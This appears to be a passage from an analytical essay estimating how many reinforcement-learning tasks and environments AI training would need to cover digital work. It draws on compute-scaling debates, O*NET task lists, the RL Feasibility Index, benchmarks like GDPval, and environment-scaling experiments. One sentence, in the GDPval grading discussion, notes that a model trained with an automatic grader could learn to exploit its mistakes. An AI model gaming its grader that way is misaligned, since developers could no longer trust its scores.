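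If reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing knowledge, the number of training tasks needed for a job will depend on how well pretraining covered that job. Programming and mathematics are documented extensively online, while how a particular insurer handles disputed claims is probably not. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers deal with such gaps through "mid-training", in which the model first learns to predict text that resembles the behavior they want. For poorly documented jobs, developers may therefore need a lot of extra text, which an estimate of tasks alone doesn't include.

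### Ord's case that returns are poor

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also uses published results to argue that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in computing for a given gain. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, as computing increases about a hundredfold. In one, the additional computing goes to reinforcement learning, while in the other it goes to inference, so the finished model thinks for longer before it answers.

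A hundredfold increase in the compute used for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the second slope as half the first. Because compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, going from 20% to 80% through training would then take twice as many factors of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this reasonably well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold.

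Ord cites estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. By his reckoning, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so he concludes that it would need a millionfold increase to match one such step.

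He accepts that reinforcement learning had been a bargain until then, because developers started from almost nothing. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger.

These results are very sensitive to the slope. Taken literally, a rise from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase implies that going from 20% to 80% would take a 4,300-fold increase rather than a 10,000-fold one. If a better method doubled the slope, the 10,000 would fall to 100 and the million to 1,000.

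Epoch AI's reply focuses on this weakness. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis, the charts have few points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Epoch AI also cites an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiment used far less computing than o1 or o3 did. It agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But it adds that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks they couldn't solve before with any amount of thinking, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

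Epoch AI is more convincing on the exact multiples, but Ord's more general point, that each further gain requires multiplying the amount of computing, is harder to dismiss. Neither side's evidence shows how many more tasks a developer would need. A 10,000-fold increase in computing requires 10,000 times as many tasks if the model attempts each one as often as before, but no new tasks if it attempts the old ones more often.

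### ScaleRL and the ceiling in its curves

The experiment that Epoch AI cites is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (chip-hours) to compare training methods and combine the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 math problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. They described the pass rate R after an amount of computing C with this curve:

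R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value reported for ScaleRL, the model makes 90% of the gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times.

For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and stayed close to the curve. When they fitted a power law, the type of curve normally used for pretraining, to the same data, the predicted ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score.

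The ceiling depends on the model and the training setup, so it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the compute. Varying the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32, with the total per step held fixed, made almost no difference.

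Khatri and colleagues didn't test a larger set of problems, leaving the effect of the amount of training data to future work. One pass through their 52,000 problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours repeated them roughly ten times. The ceiling may partly reflect that the model had little left to learn from those problems, and new ones might have raised it.

Later studies give reasons for caution about extending such curves. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on math and programming leveled off. The predictions were reliable for math tests but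 less so for programming and planning.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single scaling law holds for every environment. If that is right, a curve measured on math problems may not hold for office work.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which would be too expensive with large language models. They trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. They found the same pattern when they pretrained a billion-parameter language model on amounts of mathematical text ranging from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

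The best split of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed with the budget. For the smallest chess model in that comparison, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. If large language models behave similarly, there is no fixed ratio between the two kinds of training, and Ord's factor of a million would vary with how much pretraining a model has already had.

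## Counting down from the list of occupations

An estimate can start from jobs rather than from computing budgets or pretraining text. We would list the work people do, keep the items a model could practice on a computer, and multiply the number of items by the number of training tasks each one needs. The list exists and someone has already filtered it, but nobody has measured how many training tasks each item needs.

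### The government's list of tasks

The usual starting point is O\*NET, a free database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of which have detailed data, and more than 19,000 task statements, each describing something that people in one occupation do. O\*NET links these statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early study of how language models might affect jobs, gives "Study scripts to determine project requirements" as an example of a detailed activity. O\*NET can link a task statement to several activities or to none.

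These statements are much broader than training tasks. Preparing a payroll could be one statement in O\*NET, while a training task would be preparing the March payroll of a particular company, with its files and a grader. Below, "listed tasks" refers to the O\*NET statements.

The US Department of Labor surveys workers at a random sample of businesses, covering about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes more than four years. The August 2026 release of O\*NET updated the task ratings of 205 occupations and the "emerging tasks" of only 49, so the list may lag behind when new software changes how people work.

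Different authors get slightly different totals from the same database. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) starts with 18,797 listed tasks and drops those without a valid importance rating, which leaves 17,951.

### Which listed tasks suit reinforcement learning

The RL Feasibility Index, published in May 2026, rates the same 17,951 listed tasks by how well they suit reinforcement learning. The tasks cover 894 occupations, an average of about 20 each. Language models scored the tasks using written instructions that the researchers developed with reinforcement learning experts.

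The scoring model first classified each task by whether a person could do it mainly by digital means. Tasks that require a physical body scored zero, because training environments exist in software. This step removed 40.7% of the list and left 10,640 tasks. The model then gave each remaining task eight scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
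|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 4.5 |
| Simulation | A digital copy of the setting is cheap and faithful | 5.4 |
| Observability | All relevant information is available in digital form | 5.5 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in sequence | 4.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about progress are frequent and specific | 4.6 |
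| Tool access | The model can work through text or code | 6.1 |
| Output | The work leaves a concrete result to inspect | 6.4 |

The index combines these into one task score from 0 to 100. On average the result is almost the same as a simple mean. The eight averages in the table come to 45.3 after rescaling, and the reported average for tasks that pass the gate is 45.5. An occupation's score is the average over its listed tasks, weighted by the importance ratings in O\*NET:

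occupation score = sum of (importance × task score) ÷ sum of importance

Suppose an occupation has three listed tasks that score 60, 40 and 0, with importance ratings of 4, 3 and 5. Its score is (240 + 120 + 0) ÷ 12, or 30.

Occupation scores run from 0 to 71. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score high. More surprisingly, so do power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers. Their instruments give immediate feedback, and it is usually clear whether an action worked. Firefighters and occupational therapy aides score below 5. Chief executives and musicians also score low, even though much of their output is digital, because success is subjective and their surroundings are hard to simulate.

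### How far to trust the scores

The researchers checked their instructions against confirmed cases of deployment. In a later revision, they also compared three scoring models, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, and got similar results. This suggests the scoring is consistent, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The eight dimensions also provide less independent evidence than they seem to, since a single common factor accounts for 65% of the variation in them. The qualities may really go together. For example, a task with a concrete output is usually easier to check. But a model that rates a task as suitable overall may also be scoring it highly on every dimension.

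At least one finding changed between versions. Better-paid occupations scored higher at a given level of seniority when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring, but not when Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

The researchers also compared the index with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimate whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across all listed tasks, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the main version of those ratings. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation is only 0.38, and it is −0.10 with the ratings made by people. The overall correlation is therefore high largely because both measures give physical work low scores. The weak correlation among tasks that pass the gate doesn't prove the index wrong, because saving a worker time and being easy to train on are different things. But the comparison can't confirm the scores for computer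 work, which are the ones that matter here.

The first version of the index also included a test of whether job openings changed differently in high-scoring occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using data on 867 occupations over 51 months. The test is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model almost two years after ChatGPT, so earlier changes in openings probably had other causes. Older measures also rate most of the high-scoring occupations as exposed to AI, so the test can't show whether a change in openings is related to reinforcement learning or to AI exposure in general.

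Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only how feasible it is to train on a task, not how much training data the task needs. Tasks with higher scores may well need less data. For example, a task whose instances are all alike gets a high score for variability, and a model could probably learn it from a few examples.

### From listed tasks to training tasks

The 10,640 listed tasks that pass the gate would require 1.06 million training tasks at 100 each, or 10.6 million at 1,000 each. At the prices quoted to Barber and Denain, the lower total would cost about $200 million to $2 billion.

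Both multipliers are just round numbers. The right multiplier depends on how much a listed task varies in practice and how much of that variation a model has to see. Suppose there are 10 common payroll programs, 50 sets of state rules, 5 kinds of employer and 4 kinds of complication, such as a worker who moved to another state mid-year. That makes 10 × 50 × 5 × 4, or 10,000 combinations. A model that had to practice every combination would need at least 10,000 training tasks for this one line of O\*NET. But 50 well-chosen tasks could include every program, rule set, employer and complication at least once. If the model can learn these separately and combine them, 50 might be enough.

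Applied to all 10,640 listed tasks, the first answer gives 106 million training tasks and the second gives 532,000. The example's numbers are invented, but they show that the multiplier could easily be below 100 or above 1,000. A model that can look up a state's rules also might not need to practice with all 50 sets.

Jobs also differ in ways that no list of software and regulations would capture. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, found meaningful variation in tasks among jobs within the same occupation. The RL Feasibility Index also suggests this. Variability has the lowest average score of its eight dimensions, and at least three-quarters of the tasks that pass the gate score 4 or less on it. Of the index's dimensions, variability comes closest to measuring the need for data, but a score of 4 can't be converted into a number of training tasks. O\*NET also covers only the United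 States, and a payroll clerk in Germany works under different rules and often with different software.

Rare cases raise the multiplier further. If an unusual situation arises in one assignment out of 1,000, a random collection of 100 training tasks has about a 10% chance of including it. With 1,000 tasks the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Experts can reduce the number of tasks needed by deliberately writing tasks for the rare cases they can think of.

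The earlier budget calculations suggest how many of these tasks a developer could use at once. The worked example with 6 × 10²⁶ operations had room for 4.7 million tasks, or about 440 for each listed task that passes the gate. The smaller run, based on guesses about 2026 models, had room for 87,000, or about eight each. If the multiplier is 100 or more, a run that small couldn't cover all digital work.

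### How densely existing tests sample work

Several groups have built sets of realistic professional tasks to test models. The broadest is OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then looked within each for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o judged at least 60% of its listed tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, to be digital.

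This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one.

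Thirty test tasks for each of the 894 occupations in the RL Feasibility Index would come to about 27,000. The average occupation has 20 listed tasks, so that is only 1.5 test tasks per listed task.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers much less of the economy, but in more detail. It comes from Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts and training data, and has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), the tasks are divided equally among the three fields and take place in 33 simulated workplaces with shared files. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion on that task's list.

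The Remote Labor Index, introduced earlier, has 240 freelance projects, or about one for every four occupations.

| Test set | Tasks | What it samples | Density | Tasks for 894 occupations at that density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 44 occupations | 30 each | 27,000 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 3 professions | 160 each | 143,000 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelance projects | Not organized by occupation | – |

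A large number of tasks for an occupation can still cover little of its work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 114 test items for economists, but they cover only two of the ten intermediate work activities relevant to their work. Tasks are also unevenly spread across occupations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 test sets to O\*NET and found them heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of the US labor market.

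### Why a training set has to be larger

It would be a mistake to conclude from these tests that 27,000 tasks would be enough for training. A test only has to estimate how often a model succeeds. For a random sample of n tasks and a true pass rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At a pass rate of 50%, this is 18 percentage points for 30 tasks and 2.7 points for 1,320. The number of different kinds of work in the economy doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. (GDPval isn't a random sample, so its true error is probably larger.)

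Leaving out a situation that arises once in 1,000 assignments changes a test score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but a model trained without that situation might never learn to handle it. A training set also needs easier and harder versions of the same work, so that it stays useful as the model improves.

Grading is another obstacle to using these tests for training. In GDPval, experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and each comparison takes more than an hour. If a developer trained on all 1,320 tasks with 320 attempts each, as in the earlier example, the grading would take over 210 work-years. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to grade the work. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with one another 71% of the time. But a model trained with this automatic grader could learn to exploit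 its mistakes.

If each task takes seven hours, a length based on GDPval, 1.06 million tasks would take 3,700 work-years, and 10.6 million would take 37,000 work-years, or 8,500 continuous years. The last figure is close to the 10,000 continuous years that Barnett and colleagues estimated from computing budgets. The match is a coincidence, because a multiplier of 500 would have been as defensible as 1,000 and would have halved the result.

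### Why listed tasks are an uneven unit

The count assumes that each line of O\*NET takes the same amount of learning, but some lines cover many skills. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, three times the O\*NET average for a whole occupation. Ho compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and another author could reasonably have listed 30 tasks or 200.

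Many other lines share a skill. O\*NET has roughly nine listed tasks for every detailed work activity, and checking figures in a spreadsheet may be part of separate lines for an auditor, a budget analyst and a payroll clerk. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) relies on this overlap. It narrows O\*NET to 2,131 listed tasks in 287 computer-related occupations and sorts the work into skill categories such as data analysis, writing and design. The chosen categories cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. A shared category doesn't establish whether practice in one occupation would help a model in another.

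The total depends a lot on which list we start from. The second row below includes only tasks that score above 48.7 on the RL Feasibility Index, which are the top quarter of all listed tasks.

| Starting list | Items | At 100 training tasks each | At 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tasks that pass the gate | 10,640 | 1.06 million | 10.6 million |
| Listed tasks scoring above 48.7 | 4,500 | 450,000 | 4.5 million |
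| Computer-related tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | 2,131 | 213,000 | 2.1 million |
| Intermediate work activities, including physical ones | 325 | 32,500 | 325,000 |

The figure in the last row is misleadingly low, because an intermediate activity is so broad that 100 examples would barely sample it. Choosing broader units shortens the list, but each unit then needs more examples, so the uncertainty remains.

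O\*NET also misses some tasks. For *TaskNet* (2026), Wang, Haupt and colleagues interviewed 132 workers and used the interviews to build new task lists for six occupations. Of the 202 statements on those lists, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and another 58 refined existing ones (Nordqvist, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, 2026). The researchers then checked both O\*NET and the new lists against tasks described by workers whose interviews they hadn't used to build the new lists. O\*NET covered 79% of these tasks and the new lists 89%. If the six occupations are typical, a complete list might be about a quarter longer than O\*NET, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the multiplier.

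Counting listed tasks also ignores how long people spend on each. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use survey answers about how often workers perform 12,495 listed tasks to estimate each task's share of an occupation. To treat these shares as working time, they have to assume that all tasks in an occupation take the same amount of time each time they are done. Even rough shares would help a developer decide where to begin, since a task that fills half of a clerk's week deserves more attention than one done once a year.

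Finally, a job involves more than its listed tasks. An employee has to notice what needs doing, decide what comes first, and remember what a customer said days earlier. GDPval leaves most of this out, because its prompts supply the full context and the model answers once. A model also has to be more reliable to do a whole job than to do one task. If it completes each of 20 listed tasks correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

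## What experiments show about adding environments and tasks

The count of occupations doesn't show how many training tasks and environments a model needs for each kind of work. To study this directly, researchers train copies of one model on increasingly large collections of tasks and environments, test each copy on problems it hasn't seen, and measure how quickly scores rise as the collections grow.

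He and colleagues (October 2026) made the most direct measurement. They varied the number of environments, tasks and repeated attempts separately, which makes it possible to compare their effects.

### Environments, tasks and repeated attempts compared

He and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and repeated some of the work on two other models. The training covered five domains: math problems solved with Python, bug fixing, websites, everyday apps and web search.

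The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math. One series of runs raised the number of environments from 8 to 256, another raised the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, and a third raised the number of attempts at each task in a given environment from 1 to 32. Each series held the other two quantities fixed.

Every run in the environment and task series used about 2 million attempts and 1,000 training steps. A model trained on 256 environments visited each one about 1,000 times, compared with 32,000 times for a model trained on 8. Any improvement had to come from variety, because the total practice was the same.

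They defined error as the negative natural logarithm of the success rate on test problems, which is 0.69 at a success rate of 50% and 0.105 at 90%. They then fitted this curve to each series:

error = K × N^(−α) + floor

N is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. The floor is the error that remains however large N becomes. It is estimated at about 0.10, or a success rate of 90%. Reducible error is the error above the floor, and halving it requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α).

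| What grows | Scaling exponent | Growth needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 550 times |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an error of 1.20, of which 1.10 is reducible. Halving the reducible part lowers the error to 0.65 and raises the success rate to 52%. By these exponents, that would take about five times as many environments or 14 times as many tasks.

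The figure for attempts is much less certain, because the experiment increased attempts only 32-fold. Even within the reported margin of error, from 0.09 to 0.13, the figure could be anywhere from 200 to 2,200 times as many.

Environments had the largest exponent and attempts the smallest in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. The exponents ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 for environments, from 0.21 to 0.28 for tasks, and from 0.09 to 0.13 for attempts. He and colleagues claim that the ordering is general, but not that the exact values are.

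They also used smaller runs to predict that a 14-billion-parameter model would solve 51.7% of test problems after training with 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts at each task. It solved 51.3%. A run with the same budget that put nearly all of it into repeated attempts reached 42.9%.

Other results in the same paper fit the exponents badly. In a few trials the researchers ran to choose settings for the main experiment, success rose only from 28.1% to 31.5% as environments increased from 64 to 512. With an exponent of 0.41 and a floor of 0.10, it should have reached 55%.

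Part of the gap may arise because tasks, attempts and model size each contribute error that more environments can't remove. The paper's combined formula allows for this, but its constants still predict 40%. The trials alone imply an exponent of about 0.05, at which halving the reducible error would take about a million times as many environments. The difference, which He and colleagues don't comment on, is a good reason to trust the ordering more than the values.

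### New worlds and new variants

All 256 environments in the math series were versions of one Python tool. In some, variables persisted from one call to the next, while others cut off the output after 200 characters or divided the work among three tools. Somewhat surprisingly, these changes helped a lot on competition math, even though it doesn't require a model to cope with unfamiliar tools.

He and colleagues call these versions structural variants. They use "world" for a different code repository, app or website with its own contents. To compare variants with worlds, they kept the number of environments at 64 and changed the mix of the two.

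| Mix of 64 environments | Bug fixing | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world, 64 variants | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 worlds, 32 variants each | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 worlds, 8 variants each | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

The estimated scaling exponent is 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants, so halving the reducible error would take 4.8 times as many worlds or 12 times as many variants. In a separate test, changing only the contents of an environment, such as its starting data, helped very little, with an exponent of 0.07.

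These results support the strict way of counting environments. A clone of a hospital's records system probably teaches a model more than another version of a spreadsheet clone it has already used. But the advantage shrinks as worlds are added. For bug fixing, going from one repository to two gained 4.4 percentage points, while going from four to eight gained 0.9. (The number of variants per repository also halved each time, which hides some of the benefit.)

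The paper also has evidence on whether a model must practice every combination of features or can learn the features separately and combine them, the question raised by the payroll example in the previous section. The environment generator had four features with 4, 4, 3 and 8 possible settings, or 384 combinations. The success rate was 27.8% after training on 16 environments that together included every setting, 31.6% with 48 that together included every pair of settings, and 34.5% with 256.

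Covering each setting once was therefore not enough, but the next 240 environments added only 6.7 points. If payroll work is similar, the useful number of training tasks is between the 50 that cover each feature once and the 10,000 that cover every combination.

### More tasks in the same environments

He and colleagues found that adding tasks produced almost no gain when there were few environments. This seems to apply mainly to very small collections of environments. The exponent for tasks fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 with 64 environments instead of 256 and fewer attempts per task.

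This means that the number of tasks per occupation isn't enough information to plan a training collection, because a thousand assignments in one payroll program could teach a model less than the same thousand spread over several programs.

A study of programming supports the same conclusion. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real contest problems. Its scores leveled off early both times, and more than tripling the number of problems brought little benefit. With an exponent of 0.26, that increase would have cut reducible error by 26%.

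They also built a system in which a large model writes synthetic problems for four environments:

- writing a function from a description and examples
- finding an input that produces a given output
- predicting the output for a given input
- finding an input that makes a program fail its test

Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones improved programming scores for three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with the same total amount of training. Training on the mixture also produced better results than training on the 81,000 real problems on most of the programming measures.

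Variety was probably one reason, since in one comparison, synthetic problems based on random pieces of code worked better than ones based on solutions to existing contest problems. But the model that wrote the problems also adjusted their difficulty based on how often it could solve each one at a lower reasoning setting, so some of the gain may come from a better range of difficulty.

### Larger collections of synthetic environments

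Research groups have also built much larger collections of synthetic environments where the work consists of using software tools. For *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents collect data from the web and write tools for reading and changing it. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

They trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 of these environments and tested them on four kinds of work: database operations, web search, requests that take several turns, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The increases were large between 10 and 500 environments and smaller after that, but scores were still rising at 1,978.

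This is the widest range of environment counts in any of these experiments, but some of the overall gain may come from having any training of this kind, rather than from adding environments. The starting score is for Qwen3-8B before any of this training, while the later models had presumably also learned from the 40,000 worked examples that Dong and colleagues used before reinforcement learning. The web search score alone rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the gain in the average. It is also unclear whether the number of tasks grew along with the number of environments.

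Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, report a much smaller experiment with 50, 75 and 85 environments. Models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored higher on multi-turn tool use with each increase in environments. The second gain was smaller than the first, which they read as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even without diminishing returns.

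The comparison with other collections is more informative. EnvScaler has 191 environments, and Agent World Model (AWM), which is a separate project from Agent-World, has 526. The table gives average scores on four sets of tool-use tests.

| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
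| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

Training on the smallest collection gave the best average, and training on the largest made the bigger model slightly worse. Xu and colleagues built the smallest collection, so they had a reason to choose tests that suited it. However, Dong and colleagues also found EnvScaler better than AWM. EnvScaler improved their 8-billion-parameter model on all three sets of tool-use tasks, while AWM improved the model on only one.

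The collections differ in many ways besides size, including how realistic the requests are, how thoroughly the builders checked the environments, and how the models were trained. The comparison shows that differences in quality and method can outweigh a sixfold difference in the number of environments, but not that fewer environments are better.

Another collection, RLVE by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), has 400 environments that generate problems and adjust their difficulty to the model. In the classification by He and colleagues, RLVE is a source of new tasks, not new environments, so by their definition its 400 do not belong on the same curve as EnvScaler's 191 and AWM's 526.

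### When more environments make a model worse

In August 2026, an experiment with visual environments gave the opposite result. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues assembled 200 games and puzzles, including Sudoku, poker and mazes, in which the model must read the situation from an image. They set aside 30 for testing and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on growing subsets of the rest.

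The researchers first kept the total amount of training fixed, and scores rose and fell irregularly as they added environments. But this left less practice for each environment as the number grew, so they repeated the experiment with 256 training problems per environment, letting the total increase.

Scores still fell once enough environments were added. Success on the unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and dropped to 23.6% with 160. On the environments used to test familiar work, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and dropped to 42.1% with 160. Practice per environment no longer shrank, so the later additions must have interfered with what the model had learned from the earlier ones.

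The exact percentages are doubtful because elsewhere in the paper, the same model never exceeds 22.1% on the same 30 unseen environments, even with the best training method. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, so a few harmful environments added after the first 60 would have lowered every later score. Adding the environments in a different order might have moved the peak.

Still, other results in the paper also suggest that environments can conflict. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of environments and compared how training on each would change the model's parameters. For some pairs, the changes pointed in opposing directions, so progress on one environment tended to undo progress on the other.

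They then selected 30 environments that covered many abilities, overlapped little and rarely conflicted. Training on these 30 gave higher scores on unseen environments than training on all 170 available ones, even though the full set had 5.7 times as much training data. The scores were 12.2% against 9.8% on multi-step problems and 21.0% against 20.5% on single-answer ones, a difference too small to mean much.

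Without the rule to avoid conflicts, the method chose 34 environments, and the score on unseen multi-step problems fell to 6.8%, below the untrained model's 9.5%.

Dong and colleagues also tried generating new tasks to target a trained model's weaknesses, which they found by having an AI agent look for environments where the model failed. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests by 3.4 to 8.6 points, though the second round helped less than the first. They didn't compare this with adding the same number of random tasks, so the benefit of targeting is uncertain.

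### What could reconcile the results

Images seem to be a large part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues made text and image versions of the same six puzzles, then compared training on each puzzle separately with training on all six together. Joint training lowered the average score by 1.3% in the text version (from 70.4 to 69.5) and by 10.7% in the image version (from 48.4 to 43.2). Both versions had the same rules, so the difference must come from how the model received the information. The experiments with positive results mainly used text.

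This matters for office work because a model often has to read screenshots. If the problem persists in stronger models, environments built around a graphical interface may be harder to combine than ones that provide text or direct access to the data.

The studies also use different definitions of an environment. In the visual study, two thirds of the unseen test environments ask for a single answer, with no further interaction. If RLVE's problem generators count as sources of tasks rather than environments, many of these puzzles probably should too. The tool-use environments have more in common with one another than games like poker and Sudoku, where skill at one is little help with the other. In most tool-use environments, the model looks up a record, changes it with a tool and checks the result, so a habit learned in one is useful in the next.

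Models also got more practice in the math series, where they visited each environment at least 1,000 times, compared with 256 training problems per environment in the visual study. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained enough on some environments. Too little practice might explain some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it, because models got at least as much practice per environment in the larger collections as in the smaller ones.

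Small models may also have less capacity for unrelated skills. After training on all 170 visual environments with a fixed budget, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on unseen multi-step problems fell from 9.5% to 8.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11.2% to 12.5%. These changes are small, but they are consistent with interference becoming less of a problem as models grow.

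New environments probably help when they are well made, share some skills with the intended work and give the model enough practice. Adding arbitrary environments can waste training or harm performance. A curve measured on one collection therefore reflects that collection and the order in which its environments were added, and another collection of the same size may give a different result.

### Extending the curves to the whole economy

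The experiments are a weak basis for extrapolating from the exponent of 0.44 for new worlds to the number of workplaces a model would have to practice in before it could do most jobs.

No model trained in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters. The best current models are probably much larger, and they have seen far more software and business writing in pretraining. Each new environment might teach them less because they already know more, or it might teach them more because they are better at learning from it. In the math series, the exponent for environments rose slightly with model size, from 0.38 at 4 billion parameters to 0.43 at 14 billion, but the margins of error overlap.

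The tests are also similar to the training tasks. He and colleagues trained on math problems and tested on math competitions, and their main website tests used the same five sites as the training. The tool-use collections resemble the customer-service and database tests used to judge them. None of the experiments trained a model on, say, insurance claims and then checked its work at an insurer it hadn't encountered.

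The number of distinct worlds is even smaller. The exponent of 0.44 comes from one to eight repositories, one to eight apps and one to four websites. A separate bug-fixing series went up to 11 repositories and gave 0.46. Applying the result to 10,000 workplaces would extend the curve about 900 times beyond its last point. Structural variants can't supply that many worlds, because the generator had only 384 combinations.

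When extrapolating this far, small changes in the exponent greatly change the number of worlds needed. With an exponent of 0.44, cutting the reducible error to a tenth of its present value takes 190 times as many worlds. The reported margin of error, from 0.40 to 0.48, gives a range of 120 to 320 times as many. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes 2,200 times as many. A value near 0.3 is quite possible, for instance if new workplaces turn out to be more like variants of familiar ones than like new worlds.

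The floor matters even more at high success rates. The next table shows how many times more worlds a model that succeeds 30% of the time would need to reach a higher rate.

| Success rate wanted | Exponent 0.44, no floor | Exponent 0.3, no floor | Exponent 0.44, floor 0.10 | Exponent 0.3, floor 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 70% | 16 | 58 | 28 | 130 |
| 90% | 250 | 3,400 | 180,000 | 52 million |
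| 99% | 53,000 | 8.5 million | Out of reach | Out of reach |

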